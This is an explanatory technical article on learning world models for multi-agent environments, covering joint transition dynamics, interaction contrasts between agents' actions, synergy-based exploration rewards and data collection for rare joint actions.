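# Learning World Models of Multi-Agent Environments: How Joint Actions Shape What Happens Next

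## What a model of several agents' actions has to predict

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes when someone acts in it. Given a description of the situation and an action, it outputs what happens next, or a probability for each possible outcome. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them first. Richard Sutton's Dyna, a design from 1990, applied the idea to a program that learns a model from experience and plans with it. Researchers now use the term for both robots' internal predictors and video generators, and they disagree on what such a model must predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, accepts any learned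 representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. For environments with several agents, a narrower sense matters, in which the model takes actions as input and its predictions depend on them.

An agent is anything that observes and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game character or a person at a keyboard. When several agents act at once, the outcome depends on their joint action, which is the list of actions that all agents take at the same time step. For example, two robots can move a box together that neither could move alone, but they can also block each other in a doorway.

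### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

The usual formal description of such an environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, one set of actions for each agent, a reward function (a numerical score) for each agent, and a transition function:

P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

The joint dynamics of an environment give the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s and agents 1 to n take the actions a₁ to aₙ. A world model for several agents is an attempt to learn these dynamics. "Markov" means that once the current state and the joint action are known, earlier history does not improve the prediction.

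Lloyd Shapley defined these games in 1953, and Solan and Vieille describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015). Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward by trial and error, adopted his model much later. Littman criticized the field's single-agent formalism as "solipsistic" in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), because it could treat other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

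Littman's test game was a small version of soccer for two players on a four-by-five grid. Each player chooses to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the program executes the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. Suppose player A has the ball and tries to move east into player B's square. If B stands still, A always loses the ball. If B moves north onto a free square, A keeps the ball only when B's move is executed first, which happens half the time. The transition function therefore has to take both players' actions as input and give a probability distribution over next states, because the result depends on B's action and can be random even when both actions are known.

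Both soccer players see the whole board, but most robots and game characters see only part of their surroundings. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) sets out the cooperative version of this harder case, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In one of its motivating examples, two robots push a box. Talking takes time that they could spend pushing, so each must often decide from its own sensors.

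*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines a Dec-POMDP with the same states, action sets and joint transition function, but with a single reward for the whole team instead of separate rewards. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. Each agent has a policy, which is a rule for picking an action at each time step based on its own history of observations and actions. After the agents act, the environment draws the next state from the joint transition function, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives its reward.

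Planning is much harder when each agent sees only part of the environment. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best set of policies over a fixed number of steps, even for two agents, is among the hardest problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Their proof assumes the planner already has a table of the joint dynamics, but a world model must first learn those dynamics from data.

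### Three attackers and one enemy

An enemy in a game has 10 health. In a time step, each of three agents either fires at it for 4 damage or holds fire. One shot leaves the enemy with 6 health and two shots leave it with 2. Three shots deal 12 damage and kill it. One rule over the agents' joint action therefore predicts whether the enemy dies: it dies if all three agents fire, and otherwise it survives.

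A local model predicts from one agent's observation and action, averaging over what the other agents did in the data. For example, a local model for agent 1 might have to predict what happens when agent 1 fires and each of its two teammates independently fires with probability p.

| Teammates who fire | Total damage | Enemy's health afterwards | Probability | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
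| Both | 12 | 0 (dead) | p² | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| One | 8 | 2 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 4 | 6 | (1 − p)² | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The correct local prediction for the probability that the enemy dies when agent 1 fires is p squared. This is 0.25 with hesitant teammates (p = 0.5) and 0.81 with eager ones (p = 0.9). The probability more than triples even though the weapons, the enemy's health and the rules of the game are the same in both cases.

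The form of the output also matters. If a local model predicts the enemy's remaining health as a single number and is trained to minimize squared error, it converges to the average. At p = 0.5 the average is 2.5, but no joint action leaves the enemy with 2.5 health.

The structure of this toy example also appears in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of cooperative combat tasks. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *MA-JEPA* that whether an opponent survives a step depends on which target the whole team attacks, so a model that receives only one agent's action cannot fully predict the outcome.

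In general, the effect of one agent's action is the joint dynamics averaged over the other agents' policies. For agent 1 the formula, which appears in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reads:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

The sum runs over every combination of the other agents' actions, and π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that agent 2 takes action a₂ in state s under its policy. In the example, the teammates can combine their actions in four ways. Only one of these combinations kills the enemy, and its term in the sum is 1 × p × p.

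Multiplying the probabilities assumes that agents choose independently given the state. This assumption fails when teammates act on a shared signal. If agents 2 and 3 fire together half the time and hold fire together the other half, each still fires with probability 0.5, but the enemy dies in half of the cases instead of a quarter. The formula then needs the probability of the teammates' combined choice in place of the product, so knowing how often each teammate fires is not enough to make the local prediction.

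### Why a local model goes out of date

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the other agents are usually learning too. The averaging formula includes their policies, so every improvement they make changes the correct predictions for a local model. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and Murphy notes that it arises even when the underlying environment never changes.

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis et al., 2019) illustrates non-stationarity with repeated rock-paper-scissors. Agent 1 comes to favour paper, agent 2 learns to answer with scissors, agent 1 adapts in turn, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives non-stationarity's other common name, the moving target problem, and adds that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies.

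Collecting more data does not fix this. Suppose the team's records contain equal numbers of agent 1's shots from the hesitant period and the eager one. A local model fitted to all of them gives a kill probability of 0.53, the midpoint of 0.25 and 0.81, which is wrong for both periods. Discarding the older records helps, but it leaves less data to learn from, and the newer records will also become outdated.

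Littman's soccer experiment offers some early evidence that ignoring an opponent's actions can hurt a learner. He trained two learners for a million steps each against an opponent that moved at random. One used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and its table left out the opponent's action. The other used minimax-Q, his own method, which includes the opponent's action in its table and plans for the worst action the opponent could take. Each won more than 99% of its games against the random opponent. Against a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, the Q-learner won 26.1% of its games and the minimax-Q learner won 48.1%. The comparison is only suggestive for world models, because the tables held values rather than predictions of the next state, and the two methods also differ in how cautiously they choose actions. Another Q-learner,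 trained against a copy of itself, won 76.3% of its games against the same hand-built player, which Littman attributed to luck.

A joint model avoids the problem by taking the other agents' actions as inputs. The rule that three shots kill holds at p = 0.5 and at p = 0.9, so a model that has learned it needs no correction when the teammates fire more often. However, each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. The model also has to learn the rule, and data from one team's habitual play may not show it. For example, if two of the three attackers never fired in the same step, no record contains a kill. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) states formally that a compact model learned from recorded behaviour may encode how those particular policies and that environment ran together, rather than how the environment would respond to actions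 that nobody took.

### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of agent 1's shot is that the enemy loses 4 health in the same time step. Many of the important consequences come later and arise in two ways.

One agent can affect another by changing the environment or by changing the other agent's behaviour. For example, agent 1 unlocks a door, and ten steps later agent 2 walks through it. Agent 2 would have tried the handle anyway, so unlocking the door changes only the result of its actions. Or agent 2 sees agent 1 step into a corridor and takes another way round, in which case agent 2's actions change.

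A world model needs different information to predict the effects of each route. The joint dynamics are enough to predict that an unlocked door will open when someone pushes it, but agent 2's decision to turn aside comes from its policy. Even a perfect model of the joint dynamics therefore needs a forecast of the other agents' choices to predict more than one step ahead. A local model combines the effects of both routes in its average, so nobody can tell from the model how much each contributed.

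*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect an action has through agents' later behaviour from the effect it has through the environment. It builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which defined the part of an action's effect that travels through a chosen set of agents. The method works out how the outcome of a recorded sequence of events would have differed if one action had been changed. To isolate the effect through behaviour, it keeps the original action but has every agent act afterwards as it would have if the action had been changed. To isolate the effect through the environment, it changes the action but keeps every later action as recorded.

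In general, the two results do not add up to the total effect. Suppose agent 2 walks to a door only because it sees the door open, and the team scores one point when agent 2 gets through. Opening the door then raises the score by one point. If the door opens but agent 2 acts as it did when the door was shut, the team scores nothing. If the door stays shut but agent 2 acts as though it were open, the team also scores nothing, because agent 2 cannot get through. Both results are therefore zero, although the total effect is one point.

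Triantafyllou and colleagues handle this by measuring the environmental part in reverse. They let the agents respond to the changed action, then measure how much of the outcome disappears if the environment does not respond. With this definition, the behavioural and environmental parts always add up to the total effect. In the door example, the behavioural part is zero and the environmental part accounts for the whole effect.

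They applied the method to a simulator in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis. In one failed treatment, they estimated that the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery if the clinician had overruled the assistant at step 10 and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation. About 54% of the effect of that change came through the patient's condition, and about 46% came through the later choices of the clinician and the assistant, which a model of the patient alone would have missed. These figures depend on an assumption about how chance enters the simulator, because records alone cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

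### Rollouts, latent states and training with shared information

To predict more than one step ahead, a program repeatedly feeds a model's prediction back in as its next input. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. With several agents, each step of a rollout needs a new joint action, so the program has to run every agent's policy on the predicted situation.

Errors compound over a rollout. If each step were right 95% of the time and no mistake corrected itself, a 20-step rollout would be entirely right only about 36% of the time. A mistake about one agent also spreads to the rest. If the model wrongly predicts that the enemy survived with 2 health, all three agents may spend the next imagined step shooting at it when it is already dead. Two common precautions that Murphy describes are to start rollouts from situations that really occurred and to keep them short.

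Most models run rollouts on a latent state, a compressed description of the situation that an encoder computes from the observations, rather than on raw images or full sensor readings. Under partial observation, the latent state also has to retain information from earlier observations, because the latest one may leave out a teammate who has just gone behind a wall. An agent then has to estimate the hidden state from its own history and guess what the others will do in that state before it can apply the joint dynamics.

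When each agent sees only its own surroundings, the most common way to give a learner the other agents' actions is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning program may use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own information alone. Amato compares this with two alternatives. Control can stay centralised throughout, but that typically assumes fast and perfect communication, and the combined spaces of actions and observations grow exponentially with the number of agents. Alternatively, each agent can learn by itself with a single-agent method, but it then has only its local view, and what it has to predict changes as the other agents learn.

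A joint model suits the common arrangement in which agents train on shared information but act alone, since the training records contain the full joint action. However, Kaplowitz and colleagues point out that a policy that learns from a latent state built from everyone's information comes to depend on information it will lack once it acts alone. In their system, each agent keeps its own latent state, built from its own history. During training, a joint predictor takes all the agents' latent states and actions and forecasts, in compressed form, what each agent will observe next. Each agent's local model then updates its latent state from that forecast, much as it would from a real observation. The joint predictor does not run at execution time. Another remedy is possible when agents can communicate while they act. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent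 Dynamics Prediction* (2026) describes a design in which every agent broadcasts its latent state and last action, so that each agent's world model takes its teammates into account.

Developers use these models mainly to reduce the amount of real experience they need. They can train a policy on imagined rollouts, and a planner can compare several joint actions before the agents take one. A newer use is to generate video of a world that people can play in or explore, with a separate view for each participant. *SWAM* (2026), a model for 3D environments with several characters, starts from the observation that a convincing picture for one player does not guarantee that characters outside the frame behave correctly. *Multi-Agent Egocentric World Model with Fine-Grained Embodied Interaction* (2026) reports a related failure in first-person video. In versions of the system that did not condition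 the views on a shared set of actions, the agents' behaviour in one view no longer matched their behaviour in the other.

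## Measuring synergy and conflict between actions

To find out whether two agents' actions interact, a researcher compares four outcomes from the same starting state: both agents act, only A acts, only B acts, or neither acts. Write f(a, b) for the outcome, with 1 for an agent that acts and 0 for an agent that takes a reference action, such as standing still. The interaction contrast is:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

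The contrast is the effect of A's action when B acts, minus its effect when B stands still. If the contrast is zero, A's action makes the same difference whether or not B acts, and a model can add the two agents' separate effects. Otherwise, adding them gives the wrong prediction when both act.

The idea comes from the statistics of experiments. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), the statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction of two treatments as half the difference between one treatment's effects with and without the other. The full difference is called the "interaction contrast", a name that comes from epidemiology. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* applies this contrast to pairs of risk factors for a disease.

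Suppose a crate moves one cell when two robots push it together, but stays put when only one pushes. In another room, robots A and B stand on opposite sides of an empty cell. Either can step into it alone, but if both try, they block each other and neither moves.

| Who acts | Cells the crate moves | Cells A moves towards the empty cell |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 |
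| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction contrast | +1 | −1 |

If two robots want to move, a crate that they can only push together creates synergy, and a cell that only one of them can occupy creates conflict. A standard test problem for cooperative planning includes both. In the version in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012), an agent that pushes a large box alone stays where it is, but if two agents push at the same time, the box and both agents move one cell. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) adds the rule that two agents can never occupy the same square. The team earns 100 points for getting the large box to the goal and only 10 for a small box that one agent can move alone.

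The contrast depends on the starting state. If the crate is against a wall, it does not move no matter who pushes, so the contrast is zero. The contrast also depends on the reference action. If B's reference action is pushing and standing still is the action being measured, the crate's contrast changes from +1 to −1, because B's standing still now prevents A's push from moving the crate.

### More than two agents

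With three or more agents, some interactions appear only when a whole group acts. To isolate the interaction of a group S, a researcher adds and subtracts the outcomes for all the smaller groups inside it:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × f(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty one. Here f(T) is the outcome when the agents in T act and everyone else takes the reference action, and |S| is the number of agents in S. For three agents, the formula becomes:

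f(123) − f(12) − f(13) − f(23) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) − f(none)

This method is called inclusion-exclusion, or the Möbius transform. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses it to work out which groups of inputs a machine-learning model combines. The interactions of all the groups inside S, including single agents and the empty group, add up to exactly f(S).

In the earlier example of three attackers, each shot deals 4 damage and the enemy has 10 health.

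| Agents that fire | Damage dealt | Health lost | Enemy dead (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Three | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Interaction of all three | 0 | −2 | +1 |

Damage is additive. Each agent contributes 4, and the pair and three-way terms are zero. Death has only a third-order term, because it takes all three agents to kill the enemy. Health lost has a negative third-order term, because the enemy has only 2 health left when the last shot lands, so 2 points of damage are wasted. Whether the actions interact therefore depends on which variable is predicted, even though the shots are the same in every column.

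Testing agents in pairs can miss a third-order interaction. If an enemy dies only when all three agents fire, the interaction between agents 1 and 2 is +1 when agent 3 fires and zero when it doesn't. *Faith-Shap* (2022) defines a group's interaction this way, in the presence of particular others. If agent 3 fires with probability p, the average interaction between agents 1 and 2 is p. An estimate from the team's records therefore goes out of date when agent 3 starts firing more or less often, just as a local model does.

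The interaction of a group of n agents has up to 2ⁿ terms, so the number of outcomes to estimate grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten agents with only two actions each can require 1,024. The noise also grows. If a researcher estimates each outcome by averaging m independent trials with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the interaction is σ√(2ⁿ/m), which is 2σ/√m for two agents and 32σ/√m for ten. To measure a ten-agent interaction as precisely as a two-agent one, the researcher needs 256 times as many trials of each joint action.

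### Why the sign depends on the outcome

A positive contrast means that acting together raises the outcome by more than the separate effects would. That counts as synergy only if the team wants the outcome to rise.

Boutilier and Brafman (2011), in *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, give the example of two agents who use a table to carry blocks to another room. Each agent lifts one side, and if only one of them lifts, the blocks slide off. If the outcome is scored as 1 when the blocks fall and 0 when they stay on, the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If the scores are reversed, the contrast is +2. On the way, the agents want the blocks to stay on. Once they arrive, they may want to tip all the blocks onto the floor together, and then only one agent should drop its side.

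The measured interaction can also depend on the scale used for the outcome. Suppose each of two agents can double a machine's output, which is 1 unit per hour if neither acts, 2 if one acts and 4 if both do. The contrast is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the four outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the contrast is zero. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows the same effect in simulated data, where taking the logarithm of the outcome removes an interaction.

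The direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it, as *Annual Research Review* warns in a discussion of risk factors for developmental disorders. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.1 if neither agent acts, 0.3 if only one acts and 0.6 if both do. The additive contrast, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), is +0.1, which is a positive interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also describes a multiplicative version, which divides f(1,1) × f(0,0) by f(1,0) × f(0,1) and treats 1 as no interaction. Here the ratio is 0.06 / 0.09, or about 0.67, so the interaction is negative.

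*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. The machine's interaction is removable, but the crate's and the blocked cell's are not. The crate and the blocked cell each have only two outcomes, and three of the four joint actions lead to the same one. The contrast therefore keeps its sign on any new scale that keeps the two outcomes distinct and in the same order.

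### When chance decides a conflict

Suppose agents A and B step towards the same empty cell, and exactly one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, gets to enter. A model that predicts each agent's result separately can correctly learn that each agent enters with probability 0.5. But if it then samples the two results independently, half of its predictions are impossible, because a quarter put both agents in the cell and a quarter put neither there. A model that predicts the average outcome gives each agent an occupancy of 0.5 in the cell, which is also impossible.

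An interaction contrast for A alone does not reveal the problem. The contrast for A's average displacement is 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, but it would also be −0.5 in a world where both agents get in half the time and neither gets in the other half. Distinguishing these worlds requires an outcome that involves both agents, such as "exactly one agent is in the cell", for which the contrast is −1 with the coin toss and −2 in the other world. A model can avoid the impossible predictions by sampling the winner once and computing both agents' positions from the result.

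### Acting at the same time or in sequence

A simulator may accept all the agents' actions at once but execute them one after another. In *PettingZoo*, which presents a software library of multi-agent environments, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) argue that most game code works this way and that this causes bugs that are hard to find. If Alice and Bob try to enter the same square and the program always processes Alice first, Alice always gets it. A model that learns from this simulator has to learn the order in which the code processes the agents.

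Terry and colleagues found a bug in an implementation of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a river with beams. The bug made outcomes depend on how the agents were labelled, and it had gone unnoticed for years. A beam stops at the first dirty tile it hits. When agents tried to move into the same space, the program chose between them at random, but it always fired their beams in the same order. In one position, agent 1's beam cleaned the near tile, and agent 2's beam then passed over it and cleaned the far one. When Terry and colleagues swapped the agents' labels but kept their positions and actions, the far tile stayed dirty. For the outcome "the far tile is clean", the interaction contrast is +1 with the first labelling and 0 with the second.

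Some actions work only when agents perform them at the same time. In an example from Boutilier and Brafman, agents lift a table with blocks on it, and if they lift one after the other, the blocks fall off after the first lift. Other actions work only in sequence, as with Boutilier and Brafman's communication line, which carries messages in one direction at a time. Two messages get through if the agents take turns, but not if they transmit together.

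Another way to measure interaction is to compare simultaneous with sequential execution, which can give a different result from the interaction contrast. The enemy dies whether the three attackers fire together or one after another, so the difference between the two is zero. The interaction contrast for death is still +1, because it compares the full team with smaller teams. The two measures agree for the crate, which moves one cell when the pushes are simultaneous but doesn't move when they are sequential.

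### Information that neither action carries alone

Under an exclusive or (XOR) rule, the blocks fall off the table if exactly one of the two agents, A and B, lifts. If each agent lifts independently with probability 0.5, the blocks fall half the time. Someone who learns only that A lifted still gives them a 50% chance of falling, and the same is true for B. Someone who learns both actions knows the result for certain.

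Mutual information can express this in bits. It measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty. In the table example, each action alone provides 0 bits of information about whether the blocks fall, and the two together provide 1 bit. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: the unique information from each source, the redundant information that either source provides, and the synergistic information that only the combination provides. For XOR with independent, equally likely inputs, all of the information is synergistic.

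Synergy in this sense differs from synergy between actions in two ways. First, it has no sign, so conflicts can count as synergy too. For example, "the blocks fall" and "the blocks stay on" both give 1 bit, although their contrasts are −2 and +2. Second, it depends on how often the agents take each action. If B lifts 90% of the time and A still lifts half the time, A's action alone is a good guide to the result and carries about 0.53 bits. Only about 0.47 bits are then synergistic, although the table works as before.

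If each robot pushes half the time, the two actions together provide about 0.81 bits of information about whether the crate moves. Williams and Beer's measure assigns 0.5 bits of this to synergy and 0.31 to redundancy. The redundancy arises because either robot can prevent movement by not pushing.

Researchers disagree about how to measure redundancy, and the amount of synergy they calculate depends on the measure they choose. If the outcome is a record of two independent coin tosses, Williams and Beer's measure counts one bit as redundant, although neither toss reveals anything about the other. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on the best one. No measure can have all the properties researchers want, because some of them are incompatible.

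*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) suggests applying the method to groups of AI agents, with each agent's behaviour over time as a source and the group's performance as the target. This quickly becomes impractical as the group grows, because the decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four.

### Comparing a joint outcome with composed predictions

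Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues used the difference between the effects of acting together and acting in sequence to train agents in *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (2020). In their example, holding the base of a water bottle with one hand and then twisting the cap with the other does not open it, but doing both at the same time does.

They first trained a separate model for each agent on 100,000 steps in which that agent acted at random and the other did nothing. The model for agent A, fᴬ, takes the state of the objects, A's own physical state (such as its joint positions) and A's action, and predicts the next state of the objects. The model for agent B, fᴮ, works in the same way. To predict what would happen if A acted first and B second, they fed one model's output into the other:

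composed prediction = fᴮ(fᴬ(objects, A's state, A's action), B's state, B's action)

Both models have learned that a push does not move the crate, so the composed prediction is that it stays still. When both robots push, it moves one cell, so the gap between the prediction and the result is 1. Chitnis and colleagues gave the agents a reward equal to this gap, in addition to the reward for completing the task, to encourage them to try joint actions with effects they could not achieve one at a time.

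Another version replaces the real result with the prediction of a joint model that learns alongside the policy, so the reward is the gap between two neural networks' predictions. The learning program can then calculate directly how a small change in an action would change the reward, which is impossible when the result comes from a simulator whose internal calculations it can't access.

They tested both rewards on six simulated tasks. In four, two robot arms had to turn a bottle cap by 90 degrees, rotate a corkscrew by 180 degrees, lift a slippery ball by 25 cm, or lift a heavy bar by 25 cm. In the fifth, two ant-like robots had to push a block to a target area. In the last, two soccer players had to get a ball into a target area after both had had possession of it. The agents received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and chose from ready-made skills such as grasping, lifting or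 moving left.

One baseline chose skills at random, to check that the skills did not make the tasks trivial. Another learned from the task reward alone. Two more used surprise, a common exploration reward for reaching results that a model failed to predict. In one, each agent had learned separately, rewarded for its own single-agent model's errors. In the other, the two agents learned together from the task reward and the joint model's errors.

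The agents learned faster with the synergy rewards than with any of the baselines, and in some cases needed up to five times fewer samples to solve the task consistently. Each result is an average over five training runs. The comparison counts only steps taken with the task reward available, so it leaves out the 200,000 steps of solo experience used to train the single-agent models. However, the joint surprise baseline still lagged behind when its model was pretrained on extra experience. Its agents learned to exploit the joint model's errors rather than to cooperate.

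The version with the joint model worked best overall, but only because of the direct calculation. Without that calculation, the agents learned more slowly than when the reward used the real result. When Chitnis and colleagues removed the task reward, the agents still acted together, but not in ways that solved the task.

### Limits of the method and later work

The composed prediction can depend on the order in which the program applies the agents' models. Suppose A unlocks a door while B pulls the handle. If the program applies A's model first, it predicts an open door, and if it applies B's first, it predicts a closed one. If the door stays shut when they act together, only applying A's model first gives a gap between prediction and outcome. Chitnis and colleagues tried averaging over all six possible orders in three-agent versions of the block-pushing and soccer tasks, and found that it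 made little difference. Their reward still helped in these tasks, but they left a thorough study of the order to future work.

A gap can also come from an inaccurate model. If the crate stays still but the joint model predicts that it moves 0.3 cells, the agents receive a reward of 0.3 without any synergy. The single-agent models can cause the same problem, because one model's output may be a situation that was not in the other's solo training data. Chance has a similar effect. If one agent's kick moves a ball one cell half the time and a model predicts the average, the prediction is wrong by half a cell every time, even when the other agent does nothing. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic models could be useful here, but they used models that give a single prediction.

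Finally, the gap has a size but no sign, so the reward does not distinguish synergy from conflict. Two arms that knock over a cup while both reaching for it may earn as much as two arms that lift a heavy bar. Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, point out that the reward addresses neither conflict nor domination, their term for one robot doing all the work while the other stays idle. They instead penalize two robot arms for paying attention to the same objects. In one task, one arm holds a door open while the other pushes a block through. When the arms were rewarded only for completing the whole task, the share of steps with a conflict fell from 44% to 19% with the penalty. These averages come from three training runs whose results varied widely, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with the reward from Chitnis and colleagues.

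They also measured conflict by distance, counting every step in which the two grippers came too close. This works when the arms should stay apart, but it doesn't measure the outcome. They left the measure out for a task in which two arms lift a bar together, because the arms are close together when they succeed.

*Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps parts of this approach but doesn't need to compose single-agent models. It rewards agents for reaching new combinations of observations, and they learned better this way than when each was rewarded for what was new to it alone. But a new combination isn't evidence that the agents interacted, since two agents wandering through separate rooms produce new combinations all the time.

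*COMBO* (2024) is a video model that uses composition to make the prediction itself. It splits a joint action into the individual agents' actions, computes each action's contribution to the next frames, and combines the contributions into a single video. The model is then trained further on examples in which several agents act at the same time.

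## Collecting data that contains the interactions

To learn that a crate moves only when two robots push it together, a model needs records of both robots pushing, of each pushing alone and of neither pushing. Recorded behaviour often lacks some of these cases. Some joint actions are rare because several agents would have to depart from their usual choices at once. Others never occur because the agents follow a common plan and always act together. Collecting more data of the same kind will eventually capture the rare joint actions, but not the ones that the common plan rules out.

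### Rare combinations

Suppose each agent has five possible actions. It takes its usual action with probability 0.8 and picks one of the five at random with probability 0.2, so it takes any particular unusual action with probability 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. If the agents randomize independently, two of them take a particular pair of unusual actions with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, or one step in 625. Four agents take a particular combination of unusual actions with probability 0.04⁴ = 0.00000256, or about one step in 390,000. To have a 95% chance of recording the combination at least once, the team has to be in the relevant state about 1,900 times with two agents and about 1.2 million times with four.

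The interaction contrast compares four joint actions, so its precision depends mostly on the rarest. Suppose two robots usually stand still next to a crate, and pushing is one of their four unusual actions. In 10,000 visits to that state, the expected counts are:

| Joint action | Probability | Expected records |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand still | 0.7056 | 7,056 |
| A pushes, B stands still | 0.0336 | 336 |
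| B pushes, A stands still | 0.0336 | 336 |
| Both push | 0.0016 | 16 |

The other 2,256 records contain actions unrelated to pushing. If the outcome is equally noisy in all four cases, the standard error of the contrast is about 6.5 times what it would be with 2,500 records of each case.

If both robots acted entirely at random, they would push together in 4% of visits instead of 0.16%, but they might rarely reach the crate. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) calculated this trade-off exactly for tic-tac-toe in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. Their players follow a strong strategy but make a random legal move with probability p. At p = 0 every game is the same, so the data never contain more than 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards. Covering 90% of these boards takes 2,955 games at p = 1, while at p = 0.25 a million games cover only 89.5%.

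The result is different for positions one mistake away from expert play. At p = 0.28, 112 games are enough to cover 90% of these positions, but 100 games at p = 1 cover only 32%, because random players soon stray from expert play. The best amount of randomness therefore depends on which situations the model will have to predict.

### Actions that always occur together

Now suppose both robots push only on a shared signal, so either both push or neither does. The crate moves whenever they push. The records then fit three rules: the crate moves if A pushes, it moves if B pushes, or it moves only if both push. More records like these would not help us choose between the rules, because none would show one robot pushing alone.

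If the records leave out the signal, it is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause that makes two things vary together. Ghosh and colleagues treat the agents' intent as a hidden confounder. In their driving example, two cars set off when a light turns green, and a model of one car wrongly learns that the car accelerates because the other one moves.

Expert data may not show whether an action matters. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AnyGoal*, a benchmark for single-agent world models. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, a model can predict the next state from the current one and ignore the action. Such a model makes no errors on the expert's data, but it gives the same prediction for every other action a planner might try.

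They looked for this shortcut in trained models by keeping the state fixed and changing the action. In one task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and it nearly always heads towards the block when far away. The model's predictions responded less to the action where the expert's behaviour was this predictable. This is what one would expect from a model that had partly learned the expert's habits instead of the effects of actions, although a weak response does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

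### Adding noise to the agents' policies

Ghosh and colleagues break the link between the agents' actions by mixing noise into each policy while they collect data:

P(aᵢ | s) = (1 − σ) × πᵢ(aᵢ | s) + σ × ζ(aᵢ)

Here πᵢ is agent i's expert policy, ζ is a random choice that does not depend on the agents' intent, and σ is the noise strength, from 0 to 1. The five-action example used this rule with σ = 0.2. Each agent draws its noise independently. If the two robots can only push or stand still, σ = 0.2 makes each disobey the signal 10% of the time. Exactly one robot then pushes in 18% of steps, which is enough to distinguish the three rules about the crate.

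Their multi-agent sequential backdoor condition sets out when such records are enough to predict what would happen if someone set an agent's action from outside. A backdoor path is a connection through a common cause. In the crate example, it leads from A's action back to the signal, then to B's action and on to the crate. Knowing the past does not block this path, because B acts at the same moment as A, but including B's action in the model's input does. The resulting formula is:

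P(s′ | do(aᵢ), H) = Σ P(s′ | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, H) × P(a₋ᵢ | H)

A local model predicts what happens when someone sets agent i's action, written do(aᵢ), by averaging over the other agents' combined actions, a₋ᵢ. The world model learns P(s′ | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, H), where s′ is the next state and H is the recorded history, including the current state. Its user specifies how the other agents will behave, and nobody has to model the hidden intent.

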